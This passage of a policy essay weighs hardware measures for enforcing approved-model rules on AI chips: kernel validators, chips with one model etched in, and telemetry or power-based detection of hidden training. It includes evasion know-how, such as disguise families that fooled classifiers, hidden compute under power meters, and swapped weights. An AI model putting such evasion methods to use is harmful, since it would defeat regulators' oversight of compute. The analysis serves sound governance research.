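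But isolating a program doesn't show what it is for. One program that passed validation was a training run. The validator established that its kernels stayed within their own memory, which is equally true of approved and unapproved models. WarpGuard, a later system by Lindenmeier and colleagues, has the same limitation because it holds kernels only to their host program's intended behavior, and that program may belong to the evader.

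A validator of this kind could check a property closer to what a regulator wants. The authority could put the approved weights in a read-only region and require every multiplication kernel to take one of its two matrices from there. Honeycomb already analyzes which region a kernel reads. But attention kernels would need an exemption, and an operator could use them as in the example above.

### Chips with one model in the circuits

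Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, now makes chips with one model fixed in the metal, a design Gloria Z dismissed as too inflexible for the industry. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reported that the company emerged from secrecy in February 2026. Its first chip, HC1, can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

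Unlike a GPU, HC1 doesn't fetch the weights from memory, because its transistors encode them. According to Taalas, the chip measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven for each weight. It generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) cites Taalas's claim that this is 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200, at a tenth of the power. A GPU makes up some of this single-user difference by serving many users at once.

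This would appeal to a regulator because the operator has no weight file to swap and no kernel that would run a different model. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, so an inspector at the factory could compare those two with an approved design before production. One inspection would cover every chip of that design, but it wouldn't bind a state with its own chip factories.

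In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's co-founder, explains that users can still change the context length and fine-tune the model with adapters. The authority would therefore need to approve adapters too, or require chips that don't accept them. A hash check on adapters should work much better on HC1 than on a GPU, because HC1 has to use its built-in weights whatever the operator does.

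An authority would also have to test the chip rather than the published model. HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, and Bajic concedes that this makes its answers somewhat worse than those the same model gives on a GPU. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

If testers later found a dangerous flaw in the approved weights, nobody could correct it. The authority could ask for an adapter that reduced the problem, if the chip accepted adapters, or it could order operators to remove the chips. Removing them would mean visiting every server, whereas the authority can withdraw approval from a file by adding an entry to a revocation list.

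### Do models change too fast?

Critics usually object that fixed chips are already out of date when they are released. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that Llama 3.1 dates from mid-2024 and was already old when HC1 appeared. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the programmer Willison (2026) assumed that building new models into chips would take a long time. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*.

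Taalas replies that a new model takes only two months. Bajic counts this from when the company receives the model to when it exists in hardware. SiliconANGLE describes two months as the time to tape-out, which normally means sending a finished design to the factory. If that is right, manufacturing would make the full wait longer. Either way, two months is not obviously too slow for a regulator, because a serious safety review of a new model could take as long.

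Replacing the chips is the larger cost. An operator with 10,000 GPUs can install a new model in an afternoon, but an operator with 10,000 fixed chips has to buy 10,000 new ones. Fixed chips might be worthwhile for a model that will do the same job for a couple of years, such as transcribing calls or sorting documents, but they make little sense for a company whose customers want the latest model every few months.

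Model size is another limitation. Taalas's second chip, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips working together, and all 50 would be useless for the model's next version. Bajic planned to put a frontier model on HC2 and deploy it in the winter, so the company evidently thinks this is feasible.

AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase on November 17. The price was about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on later conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The purchase makes it much more likely that fixed chips will reach ordinary data centres, but AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs. A server with both kinds of chip can still run any model on the GPUs, so a rule that relied on fixed chips would have to require that servers contain nothing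 else capable of running a large model.

### Comparing the four

| Approach | What it constrains | Flexibility lost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared operations | Which calculations the chip performs, and on which data | Developers must declare all their work, and static declarations exclude ordinary expert routing | A design that still needs a secure guard processor |
| Restricted interface | Which commands an operator can give | No custom kernels, and new techniques wait for a new release | Frameworks to adapt exist, but need hardware that enforces their use |
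| Kernel validation | Which memory a kernel can use | Little, though some kernels need extra checks or rewriting | A research prototype on one AMD graphics card |
| One model per chip | The model itself, apart from adapters | A new model needs new chips | A working demonstration chip with 8 billion weights |

Only declared operations and fixed chips address which model is running. Fixed chips are much closer to use, but they suit only part of the market and can't be used to train new models. Declared operations could also cover training, but Petrie and Aarne's design goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. They estimated that a manufacturer that started when they published in April 2025 would need until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but says early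 versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

Whether developers cooperate may depend on the overhead. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an extra 1–2%, and about 5% to satisfy a regulation. Honeycomb's reported overhead for language models would fall within those limits, but running every expert would exceed them because it quadruples the arithmetic.

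None of the four gets rid of the list of approved software entirely, because someone still has to approve the guard's firmware, the framework, the validator or the chip's design. A mistake in any of these affects every machine that relies on it, but they should change much less often than a runtime does.

Declared operations and kernel validation would also work well together. Recomputing a result shows that it is correct, but not that the kernel did nothing else. A kernel could return the right answer for an approved model while also doing part of another model's computation. That extra work is useful only if its results are stored somewhere, so a validator could require each kernel to write only to the block of memory declared for its output. The operator could then use any kernel that passed, including a new one, without waiting for it to be added to an approved list.

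## Detecting unapproved work from a chip's behaviour

If an authority can't approve all the code a chip runs, inspectors might still recognise unapproved work by its side effects. A GPU training a model uses power, memory and network links differently from one answering questions with a finished model. Inspectors could measure those differences without reading the code or weights, so companies may object less than they would to a full audit.

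### The signals

Training repeats three phases. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of data, the backward pass calculates how each weight should change, and the optimiser update applies those changes. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. The chip's power draw dips during the optimiser update, which mostly moves numbers to and from memory.

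Training and inference also differ in memory traffic. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads every weight from memory and performs about two FLOPs with each. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights therefore reads 16 GB for 1.6 × 10^10 FLOPs, or one FLOP per byte. In training, a chip typically processes thousands of tokens together, so it does thousands of times as much arithmetic per read. The difference shrinks when a server handles many users at once or reads a long prompt, because many tokens then share each read.

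Counters inside the chip can measure both quantities. *Penrose* (2025) lists some of the counters on NVIDIA's A100, including ones that measure the number of cycles in which the matrix-multiplication units were active and the rate of memory traffic. According to Ansari, the H100 also counts instructions and traffic between chips, and the share of instructions that are multiply-adds helps distinguish AI from other work.

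Chips that train a model together exchange weight changes over the network at regular intervals. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected the largest training runs to keep tens of thousands of accelerators busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little to the internet.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Both of these policy papers cite a classifier that was 95% accurate, but neither correctly describes what the original experiment measured. Heim and colleagues describe the figure as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and Ansari describes it as accuracy at "identifying AI training".

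The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used 3,430 labelled jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the jobs in more detail. All the labelled jobs were training runs, covering 26 variants of ten kinds of neural network, and the classifier had to identify which network each job was training. The labelled data contained no inference and no climate models, so the result doesn't show how well a monitor could tell training from anything else.

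Seven sensors recorded each GPU's activity, memory use, temperatures and power draw. Weiss and colleagues divided each recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or the variation within each one. Standard classifiers trained on these summaries were more than 95% accurate, compared with 90% for the best classifier given only a single continuous stretch. Many of the 19,481 recordings came from jobs that used several GPUs. The researchers appear to have split individual recordings, not whole jobs, between training and testing. If so, the classifiers may have been trained and tested on different GPUs from the same job, which would have made the test easier.

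Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had run most of the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator. Suppose a monitor misclassifies 5% of forbidden jobs and 5% of permitted ones, and checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are forbidden. It would catch 95 forbidden jobs but also flag 495 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

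### Measuring how busy a GPU is

In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for measurements that would work even if inspectors trusted neither the server nor the GPU. In their design, an outside challenger sends tasks to the GPU and times the answers. They use four kinds of task:

- A search for a number whose hash falls below a target, which thousands of threads can share.
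- A chain of calculations that the GPU has to do one after another.
- Large matrix multiplications, which need the GPU's matrix units to finish on time.
- Hashing a block of data, which takes longer if the data are not in the GPU's own memory.

If one number in a billion solves the hash puzzle, the GPU needs a billion attempts on average. If an idle GPU takes one second on average and the GPU being tested takes two, other work is probably using about half of it. Luck affects how long each round takes, so the challenger averages many rounds and compares the result with a threshold. The matrix task competes most directly with AI work, because matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the FLOPs in language models, according to evidence cited by Monfared and colleagues. The hash puzzles also consume considerable power, and matrix tasks use less.

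These tasks can reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is busy, but not what it is doing. Monfared and colleagues call the measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim that they would resist every adversary. Neither they nor Weiss and colleagues tested an operator who disguises unapproved work as approved work.

### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari studied part of this problem in June 2026. They recorded nine standard readings from NVIDIA GPUs once a second, over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference, and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then retrained their classifier to catch them. By the end, they had 20 families of disguise.

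The classifier was 98.2% accurate across the whole collection. For a harder test, the researchers trained it without one family of disguises and then tested it on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises by an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. On that evader's disguises alone, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. The classifier most reliably caught disguises that spread training over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging for a regulator because large training runs need many GPUs.

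All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. On an ordinary server, software under the operator's control collects them, and it could replay readings from an approved job while another job ran. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided relying on that software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. As of April, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

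Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, using 17 models. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which mixed the training of a small adapter with decoy inference. Adding a rule that detected the optimiser's brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers added the rule to catch that disguise, so the higher figure may not apply to a new one. They tested only one GPU.

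### Hidden work behind a power meter

An operator could also declare some approved work and run extra work alongside it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much extra computation a power meter would fail to rule out. It assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. The operator controls all of these. Suppose the declared work uses a share h of the chip's capacity, and each declared operation costs between r_low and r_high. Inspectors have to allow for the higher cost, so an operator who achieves the lower one can spend the difference on hidden operations. If each hidden operation costs r_hidden, they can amount to

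h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

of the chip's capacity. With h = 0.5, declared operations at 0.5 to 0.6 picojoules and hidden ones at 0.25, this comes to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.2, or 20%. Uncertainty about cooling and idle power adds to the total, while the time left on the chip limits it.

On A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues found that in the worst case a power meter couldn't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule that matched the expected energy could hide at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including inspectors who could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. At Gloria Z's example site of 10,000 GPUs, hidden work using 5.9% of capacity would still reach 10^24 FLOPs in about 20 days. Inspectors would therefore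 still need an account of all the chips' time, with a power meter as a supplement.

### Approved and unapproved weights look alike

Training and inference leave different traces because they are different calculations. But an approved model and an unapproved one with the same architecture perform the same calculation on different numbers. For example, if someone removes an approved model's safeguards by slightly adjusting its weights, the altered model still has the same layers, runs the same kernels in the same order, and reads the same number of bytes from memory.

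| Signal | Training compared with inference | Altered weights compared with approved ones |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | About three times as much | Almost the same |
| Memory traffic | Extra traffic to update the weights | The same number of bytes |
| Arithmetic counters | Extra operations for the backward pass and update | The same operations |
| Network | Chips exchange weight changes | The same pattern |

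Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as "content-agnostic" and count this as an advantage because it protects trade secrets. But an authority enforcing an approved-weight rule wants to know the content of the computation, which these readings leave out.

The weights have some physical effect, since the energy of a multiplication depends on the numbers being multiplied. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's weights from physical emissions. But each new prompt also changes those numbers, and a lightly altered model has nearly the same weights as the original. The altered model might write longer answers or, if it is a mixture-of-experts model, send tokens to different experts, but prompts affect both as well. Rerunning the approved model on the same prompts would remove the variation caused by prompts, but inspectors who can do that can compare the answers instead,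 as in the sampling checks described earlier.

A chip's behaviour is more useful for detecting an unapproved model when that model's architecture differs from those of the approved models. The experiment by Weiss and colleagues suggests that classifiers can tell some architectures apart, at least when nobody is trying to confuse them. An operator could evade such a classifier by choosing an unapproved model with a similar architecture to an approved one. In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider largely could not verify which model a customer was running without seeing confidential code or data.

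### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

In 2021 and 2022, NVIDIA tried to restrict one kind of work on millions of programmable chips. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying gaming cards to compute huge numbers of hashes, which earned them coins. On February 18, 2021, the company announced that it would halve the mining speed of its new RTX 3060 (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* reported that the driver would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm. A "secure handshake" between the driver, firmware and chip would protect the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quoted the company's belief that users "cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver".

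Less than three weeks after the card went on sale on February 25, NVIDIA removed the limit by mistake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on March 16 that a new driver for developers lacked part of the limiting code. The cards accepted it because NVIDIA had signed it. The driver had no expiry date and people had already copied it, so withdrawing it from NVIDIA's site could not undo the mistake. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Hash Rate Limiter Bypassed*, reported that without the limit an RTX 3060 could compute about 50 million hashes a second, roughly twice the intended rate. Smith put the mining profit at around $5 a day.

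NVIDIA restored the limit in a later driver, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, and extended it to newly made cards in three faster models. Mining software then recovered about 70% of full speed. In 2022, after "a full year" according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, another program removed the limit completely on at least one model, the RTX 3080 Ti. That card's speed rose from 85–88 million to 117 million hashes a second. Some owners of other cards reported no improvement.

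An approved-weight rule for data centres would have several advantages over NVIDIA's mining limit. NVIDIA could not inspect cards in people's homes, and anyone who found a way round the limit could make money every day and share the method openly. A data-centre operator would face inspections and might lose its licence. NVIDIA also sold separate mining cards, but gave miners little reason to choose them over gaming cards. The slowest computed 26 million hashes a second at 125 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti computed 60 million at 120 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*.

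In other respects, NVIDIA had the easier task. It controlled the driver, the firmware and the chip, and it had to recognise only one algorithm. Miners couldn't change that algorithm much, because the Ethereum network accepted only correct hashes. An AI developer can change the batch size, the number format or the order of the work and still get a useful model. NVIDIA's accidental release applies most directly to AI chips, because it required no attack.

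### Secret classifiers, old logs and slower training

Petrie and Aarne expected people to evade classifiers of this kind. In one version of their guard-processor design, the guard scans ordinary workloads for signals such as power use, memory patterns and communication between chips. They accept that an operator who doesn't mind being caught could keep adjusting forbidden work until it passed. They offer several replies, but these mainly apply to operators who want to keep their cheating secret.

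One defence is to keep the classifier secret, so that operators can't test disguises against it. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that secrecy matters, because operators who knew how an earlier classifier worked evaded it up to 94% of the time. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep such a secret from a state, and some international agreements would require all parties to know how the checks worked.

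Another reply is to update the classifier regularly and run each new version on old logs. An operator whose disguise fooled one version would then risk being caught by every later one. This fits the experimental evidence, in which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every known disguise once it had trained on examples. The logs would be cheap to store, because nine readings a second at 4 bytes each come to about 3 MB per GPU per day, or around 11 TB a year for a site with 10,000 GPUs. They would have to be tamper-proof, and the penalty for old violations would have to be large enough to deter operators.

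Petrie and Aarne also suggest that developers hand over their kernels and other details of their work, because a false account would be hard to keep consistent with several independent signals. A language model running on site could review these records without sending them elsewhere. If the classifier flagged lawful work, the developer could reproduce the false alarm with a harmless program instead of revealing its own.

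Finally, they reply that forcing someone to disguise forbidden work can be worthwhile even if the disguise succeeds, because it makes the work less efficient. The mining limit had this effect for a time, and still reduced the RTX 3080 Ti's speed by about a quarter shortly before it was completely defeated. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 139 and 326 days. An operator who swaps unapproved weights into an approved architecture avoids this slowdown.
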